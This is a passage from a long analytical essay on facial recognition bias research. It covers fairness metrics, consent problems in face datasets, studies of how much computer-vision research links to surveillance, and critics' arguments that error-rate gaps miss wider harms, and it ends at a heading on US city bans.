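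difference measure = 1 − (difference in false match rates + difference in missed match rates) / 2

ratio measure = √(ratio of false match rates × ratio of missed match rates)

A perfectly even system gets 1 on both. Unfairness lowers the difference measure and raises the ratio measure. Take two invented systems, each tested on two groups:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False match rates | 0.01% and 0.10% | 0.01% and 0.01% |
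| Missed match rates | 2% and 2% | 2% and 4% |
| Difference measure | 0.9996 (fairer) | 0.9900 |
| Ratio measure | 3.16 | 1.41 (fairer) |

The difference measure ranks System A higher because false match rates are so small that even a tenfold gap barely changes the score. But in a search of 1,000 people, System A would give one group a 10% chance of a false match and the other a 63% chance, so a police force should prefer System B.

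Howard and colleagues applied both measures to error rates that NIST had published for 126 algorithms. More than 95% of the algorithms scored between 0.9 and 1 on the difference measure, and false matches counted as much as missed matches only when they received over 99% of the weight. The ratio measure handled the two errors better, but it has no upper limit and does not work if any group has an error rate of zero. Howard and colleagues proposed the Gini coefficient instead, which Linghu and colleagues also use, following an international standard. The coefficient also has a loophole, because merging groups can lower it. Error counts of 5, 5 and 10 in three groups give a coefficient of 0.25, but merging the first two groups leaves counts of 10 and 10, which give a perfect score of 0.

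Kotwal and Marcel (2023), in *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition*, object to relying on error rates at all, because these reflect only the few pairs that the system gets wrong at one threshold. They prefer to compare the full distribution of scores in each group. This may reveal a weakness in the software that isn't visible at the chosen threshold, but an operator can't use it to work out how many people errors will affect.

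Many research papers use a simpler measure, the spread of accuracy across groups. It is hard to defend because it is normally calculated using the best threshold for each group, and few real systems set a separate threshold for each group. By this measure, CosFace is fairer than a similar AdaFace model, with a spread of 0.53 against 0.67, but at a common threshold CosFace has the larger gap in false matches for all three non-Caucasian groups. Linghu and colleagues strongly discourage researchers from using the measure.

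### Collecting the faces

Most of these experiments need photographs of many thousands of people, and researchers have usually taken them from the web without asking. In January 2019, to help make facial recognition fairer, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs from the sharing site Flickr with detailed measurements of each face. In March, NBC News reported that the people pictured had not agreed to this use of their photographs. The photographers had allowed reuse of their pictures, but many did not know about IBM's project. IBM offered to remove photographs on request but had published no list for people to check whether they were included. An Illinois resident sued the company in 2020 under the state's biometric privacy law.

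Paying people did not guarantee proper consent. In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that workers for Randstad, a staffing firm hired by Google, had offered people five-dollar gift cards for scans of their faces. Google wanted face unlocking on its Pixel 4 phone to work for people with darker skin. Some of the workers said managers had sent them to find homeless people in Atlanta and told them to hurry people past the consent form or describe the scan as a game. Google suspended the project and said it was investigating.

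Sony AI took a more careful approach with its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, published in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony paid the participants and asked them to describe their own characteristics, and it lets them withdraw their pictures. The set is for testing systems and is far too small to replace training collections. It is also small for measuring rare errors, since a group of 50 people yields only 1,225 pairings of different people.

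*A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test commercial face recognition services without building a collection of pictures. A program searches the web for recent pictures of named celebrities and athletes, sends them to the services and keeps only the scores. It uses these scores to work out which pictures show the right person, and the resulting error rates closely matched those from 200 hours of labelling by hand. In a test of five services, accuracy was lower for Asian women. The method lets outsiders check products that NIST does not test, but the people pictured still have no say in whether their pictures are used.

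## Counts of research papers, patents and grants

Researchers have published many tests and experiments on differences in error rates between demographic groups, but the number of these studies alone cannot show that research on the harms of facial recognition has concentrated on bias. Showing this would require counting papers on bias, privacy, surveillance and economic effects by the same rules. The published counts measure related things, such as how much research contributes to surveillance and what ethics conferences publish.

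### Human data in computer-vision research

Facial recognition is one of many tasks in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) examined how much computer vision research feeds into surveillance. *Nature* published a version of the study in June 2025. The researchers collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, the field's leading conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite CVPR papers.

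To see what the technology does, the researchers randomly selected ten papers for each year of the 2010s, each paired with a patent citing it, for a total of 100 papers and 100 patents. A team of six read the documents line by line, including the figures, and half of them were coded by more than one person. Each document got one label, for the most specific kind of human data it dealt with.

| Kind of data | Papers | Patents |
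|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces or eyes | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices or streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal data, such as preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified, such as "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Non-human data only | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the study's best-known result, that 90% of papers and 86% of patents extract data about humans. Every paper in the sample had been cited by a patent, so the 90% figure may not hold for computer vision research as a whole. The samples are also small, which leaves a margin of error of six or seven percentage points.

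A critic could object more strongly to Kalluri and colleagues' definition of surveillance. At its most general, it covers gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people, whatever the purpose. Under that definition, a driverless car that detects a pedestrian in order to brake is carrying out surveillance. One of their examples of data about human spaces comes from a paper on dividing a scene into objects, illustrated with a picture of an office. Without the row for human spaces, the totals fall to 72% of papers and 70% of patents.

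Some publicity went beyond the study's evidence. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a news page that carries the journal's press release, claims in its headline that most computer-vision research is "for spying on people". The 90% figure is based on the kind of data a technology takes in, not on what anyone does with it. The Oxford Internet Institute, in *Wake up call for AI* (2025), wrote more cautiously that most of the patents can be used in surveillance technologies.

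Kalluri and colleagues have a good argument for counting papers broadly, because researchers often describe work on people as work on "objects". The text of one paper on classifying objects never mentions humans, but tiny labels in its first figure include "person" and "person sitting". Another paper describes a method for finding the important regions of an image, and its test pictures include people walking on a pavement. A count based on researchers' own descriptions of their work would miss both papers.

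### What made a patent a "surveillance patent"

The researchers searched the full collection by keyword. They listed words that suggested human data, read ten random patents containing each word, and dropped the words that proved unreliable. "Store", for example, usually referred to computer memory. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of the 57 remaining words and phrases. These include "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "purchase" and "recommend". They counted a paper as contributing to surveillance if at least one such patent cited it.

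By this measure, 50% of the 664 papers from the 1990s that were cited by patents contributed to surveillance patents, compared with 79% of the 2,327 from the 2010s. The number of papers contributing to surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of this rise came from a 3.5-fold increase in the number of papers cited by any patent, while the share linked to surveillance grew by a factor of 1.6.

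The method may explain part of even that smaller increase. Suppose 30% of patents contained a listed word for reasons unrelated to surveillance. A paper cited by one patent would have a 30% chance of being wrongly counted, but a paper cited by five would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵, if the patents are independent). The share could therefore rise just because patents became longer or cited each paper more often. Reading ten patents per word helps rule out the worst keywords, but ten is too few to measure the search's error rate.

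The study also compared paper titles without relying on the keywords. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of titles in the 1990s, while "person", "action" and "semantic" were typical of the 2010s. The field probably did shift towards studying people, though the fivefold figure is a poor measure of how much.

The study also found that at 74% of institutions with at least ten papers cited by patents, most of those papers were linked to surveillance patents. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT were the top producers of such papers, according to Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers, Abeba Birhane, works. That ranking partly reflects how much each institution publishes.

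### A narrower definition and a much smaller number

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, arrived at 5.5%. Working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they used software to pick out the tasks named in the titles and abstracts of about 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They counted six tasks as surveillance:

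- recognising faces
- following a person from one camera to another
- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

About 14,000 papers mentioned at least one of the six terms, and the proportion stayed fairly stable. It would still have been under 7% if general terms such as "video surveillance" had been included. Face recognition was the most common of the six, with over 1,000 papers in 2019.

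The figures of 5.5% and 90% differ because the two teams counted different things. Acharya and colleagues looked at computer-vision papers of all kinds and required a specific task, while Kalluri and colleagues looked at papers with patents and accepted almost any data about people. The lower figure surely understates how much research is useful for surveillance, and Acharya and colleagues call it conservative. They describe a 2019 paper on tracking people across six cameras in a supermarket, which succeeded mainly because of general methods for training neural networks. About half of that year's computer-vision papers dealt with general-purpose tasks, and Acharya and colleagues excluded most of this work from their count.

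*The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found that 44% had military or surveillance ties. In the facial recognition category, 83% had surveillance ties, though that percentage could come from as few as six sponsors. The study counted a tie anywhere in a sponsor's business, so the figures cannot show that sponsors steered the research.

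### What ethics researchers publish

All these counts cover research that builds the technology. They suggest that critics have plenty of surveillance to study, but they don't measure how often critics study it. The best evidence on that comes from FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) sorted 224 items from the FAccT conference's 2018 to 2021 proceedings by topic, allowing more than one topic for each. Fairness came up in 69% of the items, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17%. Privacy had no category of its own and was included in a group of other topics that came up in 31%. Discrimination between groups was the most common theme among the fairness papers.

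This is the closest anyone has come to a direct comparison, and it favours the claim that bias dominates. But the conference has fairness in its name, so it will attract papers on that subject. People who discussed the researchers' questionnaire suggested that privacy research may have better outlets elsewhere. The papers also cover machine learning in general, including its use in loans and criminal sentencing. When Laufer and colleagues mapped which papers cite each other, bias in computer vision formed one of the ten largest clusters, with *Gender Shades* as its most cited paper. Privacy and security formed another.

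Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*. They read the main parts of 526 papers from FAccT and a similar conference, AIES, over the same four years, and graded how seriously each paper treated unequal harm. They found that 40% of the papers didn't mention any impact on individuals or groups, and another 31% mentioned it only in passing. The share with no mention fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021. When papers did name the people affected, race and gender came up far more often than anything else.

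The two results are compatible, because a paper can propose a mathematical definition of fairness without discussing anyone a system has treated unfairly. Neither study can show how much attention other harms receive. Birhane and colleagues designed their grades around unequal impact and acknowledge that a paper on China's social credit system, which rewards and punishes citizens' conduct, did not fit the scheme.

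### Grants and policy documents

*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) compares research on reducing bias with research on whether machines could have rights or moral status. It argues that AI ethics gives too much attention to imagined future machines and too little to people harmed by existing systems.

| | Reducing bias | Rights and moral status of machines |
|---|---|---|
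| Publications | 8,769 | 9,694 |
| Separate grants | 3,808 | 1,384 |
| Policy documents | 902 | 136 |
| Grants per 100 publications | 43 | 14 |
| Policy documents per 100 publications | 10 | 1.4 |

The figures don't fit the argument well. Bias research has three times as many grants per publication as robot rights research and seven times as many policy documents, so funders and governments already seem to favour it. Karthikeyan and Boudourides base their claim of a blind spot on the similar number of publications, which they think is out of proportion to the documented harm. Robot rights research is also a weak comparison, because bias research could be far ahead of it and still trail research on privacy or on the effects of automation on jobs.

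### The comparison nobody seems to have made

None of these studies compares the number of facial recognition papers on bias with the number on privacy, surveillance or economic effects, and no other count that does so has been found. There is therefore no proof that most research on the technology's harms is about bias. The result of such a count could depend on which publications it covered. Computer scientists publish most of the work on error rates, but work on privacy and policing also appears in law, criminology and economics journals, which a search of computing conferences would miss. Even if most of the papers were about bias, that would not prove that bias research had displaced work on other harms, since some of the researchers might otherwise have studied something unrelated to harm.

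The evidence is better for the narrower field of bias in biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) summarises the 2020 survey by Drozdowski and colleagues, which found that most studies looked at recognition algorithms, mainly for verification, and used statistical definitions such as equal error rates. Researchers in this area have thus concentrated on one form of bias, but the survey covered only bias research, so it cannot measure how much work was done on other subjects.

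Individual studies often state their limits openly. The Federation of American Scientists leaves privacy and mass surveillance out of its report. It starts from the idea that face recognition has an objectively correct answer, so it treats bias as a matter of errors. In discussing US immigration officers who use the technology to check people's status, it describes the harm of an American citizen being detained or deported after a false match, but not the effects of correct matches on immigrants. This limit is reasonable for one report, but if most reports share it, the effects of accurate systems will receive little study.

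### Why bias attracts researchers

Error gaps are quick and inexpensive to study. A researcher can download a shared set of face images, run a free model on it and have results within days. Finding out whether cameras change how people behave in a city may require police records, interviews and years of waiting. Companies and governments also keep many uses of surveillance secret, which is why Garcia and Katirai resorted to lists of conference sponsors. Researchers at FAccT show the same preference for ready-made data. Laufer and colleagues counted 75 papers there that used an existing dataset and only 23 that used original data from the real world.

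An error gap also gives engineers a number to reduce. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, reviewed 415 papers on bias and found that 253 dealt with uneven performance between groups. A similar number, 246, dealt with predictions that depend on a trait such as sex, as when a bank's software approves more loans for men. Some papers dealt with both, but uneven performance is the main concern in biometrics. Li and colleagues define it through the largest difference between any two groups a and a′:

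largest value of |d(a) − d(a′)|

Here d is any measure of performance, such as an error rate. A system is free of this kind of bias only if the result is zero for every measure. Researchers can use this number to compare methods and publish improvements. It is much harder to agree on a number for how much cameras discourage people from attending a protest.

The 2020 Fair Face Challenge gave every team the same new collection of face images and asked for accurate verification with less bias by sex and skin colour. It drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company that supplied surveillance systems, helped to label the images and paid for prizes of €1,000 and €500. Garcia and Katirai object that fairer software could also make surveillance of Arab communities more effective. Some critics argue more broadly that a focus on bias suits companies.

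Discrimination law probably adds to the appeal of studying demographic bias. Many countries prohibit unequal treatment by race, sex or age, and researchers usually compare the same groups. Lawyers and regulators are therefore familiar with the kind of complaint that arises when software fails more often on Black women. A system that tracks everyone equally well may raise problems under privacy law, but it has no such gap in error rates.

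These explanations are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. Laufer and colleagues asked 918 people involved in FAccT to rate its research topics, and 60 responded. Respondents rated the development of algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit but considerably lower for benefit to society and priority for future work. If that small group is typical, academic rewards may favour technical work on fairness even among people who doubt that it is the most useful.

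## Arguments that error gaps are too narrow a question

Most critics of bias research accept its measurements but object that comparing error rates cannot settle whether to use facial recognition, and that narrowing the gap may do harm. Some want a ban, while others want researchers to study police forces, employers and everyday products as closely as they have studied software.

### Whether better recognition helps the people recognised

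Julia Powles, a legal scholar, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2018 that work on fixing bias diverts attention from whether anyone should build a system at all, and draws more people into it. The software developer Nabil Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, had already used similar reasoning about the police. His argument runs roughly as follows:

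1. Software that often fails on Black faces gives Black people some temporary cover from surveillance.
2. The people who control facial recognition on a large scale will mostly use it against Black people.
3. Making the software work on Black faces removes the cover and leaves control where it was.

Hassein sympathises with efforts to remove bias from software, but police cameras concern him far more than any other use of facial recognition. He cites the Baltimore police, who used it to identify people in the unrest that followed Freddie Gray's death. He concludes that Black people have no reason to support removing bias from the software and could instead demand a ban on police use.

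The first premise is the weak one because it holds only for some errors. A camera that fails to find a face or a search that misses a match protects someone from being identified, but a false match brings an innocent person under suspicion. Hassein wrote two years before NIST's 2019 tests, in which African Americans had some of the lowest rates of missed matches on mugshots and elevated rates of false matches. Software with these error rates gives Black Americans little protection from a mugshot search and adds a risk of wrongful suspicion. Fewer false matches would therefore help them even if they opposed every police use of facial recognition.

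The second premise fits the police better than it fits private business. *Correcting Bias in A.I* (Silk, 2022) describes a protest by Uber drivers over the company's identity-checking software, which failed to recognise many Black drivers, who then could not work. That kind of failure gives nobody useful cover. The two uses are hard to separate, though, because a company that improves its software for log-ins can also sell it to the police.

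*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) similarly argues that repairs can entrench facial recognition by making it more credible while nobody asks whether it should exist. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, links the five-dollar face scans of homeless people to "predatory inclusion", a term for schemes that include marginalised people but do them more harm than good.

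A common reply is that if conscientious people refuse to work on a technology, less conscientious people will build it. An essay in the magazine Prospect describes the same dispute among architects over designing execution chambers and cells for prolonged solitary confinement. Those who favored refusal won that dispute. The case for refusal may be harder to win for facial recognition, since 99 developers entered NIST's 2019 tests and many suppliers would remain if a few refused.

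The claim that research on bias diverts attention from wider questions is also hard to test, because no count of research shows what researchers would have studied instead. Some restrictions on police use of facial recognition even followed publicity about bias.

### Harm from systems that make no mistakes

In their 2018 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, law professor Woodrow Hartzog and philosopher Evan Selinger compare the technology to the Trojan horse, a gift that people welcome for its convenience and come to regret. Selinger and Hartzog (2020) explain their reasons at more length in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*.

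Critics of the focus on error gaps first argue that faces differ from other means of identification. Police can photograph faces from far away, in crowds and without touching anyone, and a person who hides their face attracts more suspicion than one who wears gloves. Governments also already hold photographs of people's faces. The FBI could search about 640 million photographs, compared with 145 million fingerprint records.

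Selinger and Hartzog argue that people in power will want to use an accurate system more often than an inaccurate one. People who expect the government to identify them may stay away from protests or places of worship, although they have done nothing wrong. Officers could also use minor offences as a pretext for going after journalists and whistleblowers. If this is right, accuracy does not remove the danger and may increase it. Selinger and Hartzog conclude that police should not have the technology at all.

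Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 after a false match, said he did not want his daughters' faces in a government database even if the technology became accurate.

In a later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog uses the idea of obscurity to unify the argument. A woman walking across a city is visible to thousands of people, but hardly any of them know who she is or where she went next. Facial recognition can remove that protection. Harmless uses, such as unlocking a phone, get people used to losing it, and US law does little to defend it.

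The best reply is that a tool can be both accurate and dangerous and still be worth having under strict rules. A wiretap records exactly what a suspect said, and many countries allow one with a judge's permission. Selinger and Hartzog themselves ask why the US has no comparable federal rules for facial recognition. Legislators could require a warrant for each search, limit whose photos go in the database being searched, and make police delete the images of everyone else. Supporters also point to missing children found and violent criminals identified, benefits that a ban would give up.

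Hartzog answers that limits will not last, because each accepted use makes the next one seem normal. This prediction about politics is the main point of disagreement, and testing software cannot settle it. Researchers could measure whether surveillance discourages protest. Selinger and Hartzog support the claim that it does with examples, which show that the fear is real but not how many people change their behaviour.

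In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019), Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, thinks the technology's basic fault is that it attaches numbers to the human face. He holds that systems that sort bodies this way always help to define race and make it visible, whatever their designers intend, and that racism depends on reducing people to bodily features. The harm would therefore remain even if the software recognised every face perfectly. He wants controls like those on plutonium, with a ban on almost all uses and perhaps an exception for devices that help people with poor sight.

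Stark gives too little support for the step from numbers to race. A phone can compare its owner's face with a stored template without putting the owner in a racial category. His argument works better against facial analysis that labels people by race or sex. One of his examples is an app with filters called "Asian, Black, Caucasian and Indian", which altered photographs but did not identify anyone.

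Stark claims that facial recognition would incline even a society without racism towards sorting people by group. This view still has some support. The DenseFace experiments, in which templates crowded together differently for different groups, suggest that templates can carry information about a person's group, and an operator could use that information to sort people. But this shows only that such a use is possible. Stark offers no evidence that could separate the technology's effect from that of the racism already present where people use these systems.

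### Measuring the software and missing the institution

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a police force or a court, of which software is only one part. People decide what to do with the software's output, so equal error rates in the software do not guarantee fair treatment, and researchers who measure only the software cannot know whether the outcome is fair.

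Their main example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its developer might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some level if courts use certain cut-offs. The guarantee may fail if judges follow the score only some of the time, and it may be worthless if they overrule it more often for defendants of one race.

Officers' review of face search results can create a gap between groups even when the software has none. In an invented example, software produces 100 false matches in each of two equally large groups. Officers correctly reject 90 in one group but only 70 in the other, so the police suspect 10 innocent people in the first group and 30 in the second. More careful review could also cancel out a gap that the software did have.

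Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap and describe several related ones. Developers may move software from one setting to another where its assumptions fail. They may also treat fairness as a formula, although people judge it partly by how a decision was made. For example, an American employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but may lawfully fire the same person for another reason, even though the result is the same.

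Introducing a tool can also change how the people around it behave. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. If the score measures how dangerous a defendant is, they may come to give danger more weight than rehabilitation, which the score doesn't measure. Finally, researchers who start from the technology never compare it with using no technology.

A benchmark of genuine photographs would not predict the results of some police searches. The privacy group EPIC reports that police have edited the photographs they search with, for example by using a blur tool to add pixels to a poor image. Selinger and Hartzog mention a case in which investigators had no usable picture of a suspect and searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom the suspect resembled.

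Where the police put their cameras can also affect groups unequally, even if the system never makes a false match or misses a true one. In an invented example, two similar districts each have 1,000 people whom the police want over unpaid fines. Most of the wanted people in the first district belong to group A, and most of those in the second belong to group B. Without cameras, officers find 10% of them in each district. The city then installs an error-free system in the first district only, and officers there now find 60%.

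| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people in the district with cameras | 800 | 200 |
| Wanted people in the district without cameras | 200 | 800 |
| Stopped in the district with cameras (60%) | 480 | 120 |
| Stopped in the district without cameras (10%) | 20 | 80 |
| Total stopped | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |

The error gap is zero by every measure, but a wanted person in group A is two and a half times as likely to be stopped. This difference may also grow. Police records will show 600 stops in one district and 100 in the other. If the force treats the records as evidence of where offenders live, it will put its next cameras in the district that already has them.

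A researcher would find the problem in this example by comparing stops in group A with stops in group B, so the example supports measuring gaps between groups in outcomes as well as in errors. The example also leaves out any benefit from the cameras. If they reduced burglary, people in the first district might be glad to have them.

In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) would like researchers to borrow more from his discipline, which already has more specific terms and theories than "bias" for describing how inequality persists. In the two districts, for instance, the useful questions are who chose the location and whether the residents had any say.

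One reply to Selbst and colleagues is that nobody can study everything at once, so researchers have to choose carefully what to leave out. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that large institutions also depend on leaving things out. A data scientist and a caseworker at an employment office need different information, and neither could work if they had to know everything the other knows.

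Selbst and colleagues accept much of this. They say it is impossible to design for every social circumstance, and suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical one. For a face search, this could mean testing the software together with the officers who review its results. Audits can already have this wider scope. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes proposals that cover how organisations design a system and involve policymakers, operators and advocacy groups.

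### Where the faces came from

Other critics argue that a collection of face photographs can be wrong to use even if it is perfectly balanced. Somebody gathered the photographs for a purpose, from people who may have had little choice. Counting how many people of each race are in the collection doesn't show what that purpose was or whether they consented. To balance a collection, researchers may even gather more pictures of groups that the police already watch closely.

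Critics can draw on many examples from the history of facial recognition datasets. The US Army Research Laboratory gathered an important early collection, FERET, in the 1990s. Two later collections, released in 2009 and 2011, contained photographs of people who had been arrested by police and had since died. Nikki Stevens, Jacqueline Wernimont and Os Keyes found that NIST's tests used images of exploited children and US visa applicants without consent, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*.

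The use of mugshots to test facial recognition is awkward for bias research, because the best evidence of gaps in false matches comes from NIST tests that include them. Mugshots also reflect whom the police chose to arrest, and many of those people were never convicted.

History can also influence who benefits from a repair. Hassein recalls that manufacturers designed colour film for lighter skin. They later improved how it rendered dark tones, mainly because furniture makers and chocolate sellers wanted their products to look good. Darker-skinned people had also complained, and they benefited from the change.

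Poor data does not explain every failure, either. Britain's Home Office learned from its own user research that an online passport photo checker worked less well for ethnic minorities, but launched it anyway because it judged the overall performance sufficient. Officials already knew about the gap, so measuring it again would only have confirmed it.

The strongest objection to this argument is that a system's origins do not determine its effects. A search tool trained on improperly collected photographs may help find a missing child, and a government could use one trained only on photographs of willing, well-paid adults to track protesters. The critics have identified a wrong done to the people in the photographs, which is separate from the finished system's effects on others.

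Requiring consent also limits what researchers can measure. Sony's set of consenting participants is too small to measure rare false matches in narrow groups, which NIST did using millions of government photographs. If researchers gave up such records entirely, they would be much less able to detect the errors that put innocent people at risk. Allowing narrow use of the records for testing, under independent oversight, would be a reasonable compromise, though the people pictured would still have no choice.

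### Everyday products that nobody would call faulty

Police facial recognition receives a great deal of attention from people who study the harms of machine learning. The case for looking more at feeds, adverts, prices and workplace software rests on these claims:

1. Such products reach far more people than police face searches do.
2. They can change what people read, pay or do without making anything a user would recognise as an error.
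3. If a product changes everyone's behaviour by the same amount, a comparison between groups shows no difference.

It follows that a large effect could escape a field that looks mainly for gaps. To put this in symbols, let groups A and B have n_A and n_B members, and let e_A and e_B be the average effect on one member of each. Then

gap = e_A − e_B

total effect = n_A × e_A + n_B × e_B

If a pricing system charges everyone one dollar more, the gap between groups stays at zero while the total extra cost grows with the number of customers. The table compares such a system with wrongful arrests, again using invented round numbers.

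| | Pricing system | Wrongful arrests |
|---|---|---|
| People affected in a year | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Loss per person | $1 | $100,000 |
| Total loss | $1 billion | $100 million |

The pricing system is not ten times as bad just because its total is ten times as large. Hardly anyone would notice the missing dollar, whereas an arrested person may lose a job or a home. Many people would think it wrong to let 1,000 people suffer that to save everyone else a dollar. The sum also leaves out rights, since a wrongful arrest takes away someone's liberty and a slightly higher price does not. And the extra dollars go to sellers, whose gain offsets part of the loss, while nobody benefits from jailing the wrong person.

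Uncertainty matters even more. If a study finds an average loss of one dollar, with a margin of error of two dollars either way, multiplying by a billion gives a total anywhere from a loss of $3 billion to a gain of $1 billion. An effect almost too small to measure has become a huge, unreliable number. The calculation is a good reason to study a product closely, but it doesn't reliably show how the product's harm ranks against others.

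Small effects are also expensive to detect. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two versions of a product and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the effect is δ standard deviations (the standard deviation is a measure of how much people ordinarily differ), the number of people they need in each group is about

15.7 / δ²

Researchers need about 157,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. A large platform can easily run a study of that size, but outside researchers usually can't without the platform's help.

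Even a very large experiment can miss an effect that spreads to the people used for comparison. If one shop's pricing software leads its rivals to raise their prices, customers of every shop pay more. Comparing the software's customers with everyone else will then show little or no difference, and so will comparing demographic groups. Researchers have to compare whole markets or cities, or compare outcomes before and after a change.

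A sceptic can fairly reply that a product can reach many people without harming them. Search engines and recommendations save people time, and a small effect on a billion people may be a good one. Field experiments and economic studies have found some effects of this kind and failed to find others, so wide reach alone does not show that everyday products do more damage than police systems. Comparing groups is also useful here, because a product that affects everyone may affect some people more, as when an advertising system shows a job mostly to men.

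### Whether "wider effects" is too vague to study

Everyone in the field understands what a false match rate is, but "wider effects" can mean lost privacy, higher prices, fewer protests or a change in how police officers think. Critics of the idea can fairly ask what result would show that a system had no wider effects, because if no result could, the phrase can't guide research.

A broad search for effects is also likely to produce false positives. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A study of how cameras affect a city could easily include that many outcomes.

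De Troya and colleagues sympathise with wider research but concede that the field still has no way to understand how risks spread through institutions. Their example is job-recommendation software that shows some people fewer suitable vacancies. Those applicants may feel alienated, caseworkers may have to deal with complaints, and employers may see fewer good candidates. These effects are all plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

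The objection is right about the label, but researchers can still ask more specific questions, such as whether arrests rose in districts that installed cameras compared with similar districts that didn't, or whether customers paid more after a shop adopted pricing software. They can reduce the risk of chance findings by stating the outcome, comparison and period before looking at the data. Some effects will still be difficult to study. A person who decides not to attend a protest usually leaves no record, and surveys depend on people knowing and reporting why they stayed home.

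### The defence of bias research

Facial recognition errors can seriously harm identifiable people. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for almost 30 hours for a robbery he had not committed. The wrong done to him was clear without any theory of surveillance. Fixing such errors directly helps innocent people in his position, while research on society as a whole brings slower and less certain benefits.

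Courts also know how to deal with bias. Under one guideline in American employment law, a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of another's is a warning sign. If an employer hires 50% of its white applicants and 35% of its Black applicants, the ratio is 70%. Selbst and colleagues explain that a low ratio is only the start of the legal argument. The employer can defend its hiring test as necessary for the job, and the applicant can answer that a less discriminatory test would work as well.

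Ethics advisers to the UK government noted in 2019 that police use of live facial recognition lacked independent oversight. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of the technology and won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The judges ruled that the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex, and Bridges did not have to prove that it was. They also found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, so complaints about matters other than errors can succeed in court too.

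Audits can expose faults that companies and public bodies have missed or kept quiet about. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's automatic picture cropping often favoured white faces over Black ones, which led to an open audit. It also describes outside audits that found an algorithm at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, to be discriminatory. DUO provided the data and documents for those audits. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites the improvements that followed *Gender Shades* as evidence that public audits work.

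Outsiders often lack the access that DUO gave. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) notes that companies usually protect their code and data as intellectual property. It also warns that using a system can change the behaviour that later data records, so an audit may go out of date. Yet Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial products without seeing any code. This is an advantage of studying errors, because an outsider can measure an error gap without the company's permission but usually needs its records to find out how the product affects a whole population.

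Bias researchers do not necessarily want more facial recognition. In an interview for Radical AI's *IBM, Microsoft, and Amazon Disavow Facial Recognition Technology*, Deborah Raji describes her alarm when, as a young engineer, she discovered that many datasets had no faces like hers. Buolamwini (2022), in *The IRS Should Stop Using Facial Recognition*, opposed the US tax agency's use of face checks by the company ID.me. The Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group Buolamwini founded, quotes Hartzog's view that the technology is harmful when inaccurate and becomes more oppressive as it gets more accurate.

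These auditors oppose surveillance, so it would be unfair to accuse them of caring only about accuracy. But their opposition does not fully answer Hassein's criticism, because a company can use a critic's audit to improve its software and then sell the better version to the police.

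## What companies and governments did with the bias findings

Some companies and governments responded to the bias findings by repairing the software and leaving the larger questions alone. Others cited bias while restricting facial recognition for reasons that would still apply if the software never made a mistake. Their laws and public statements record the reasons they gave, but not how much each one counted. Only the first response fits the view that research on bias diverts attention from surveillance.

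### City bans and state laws in the United States

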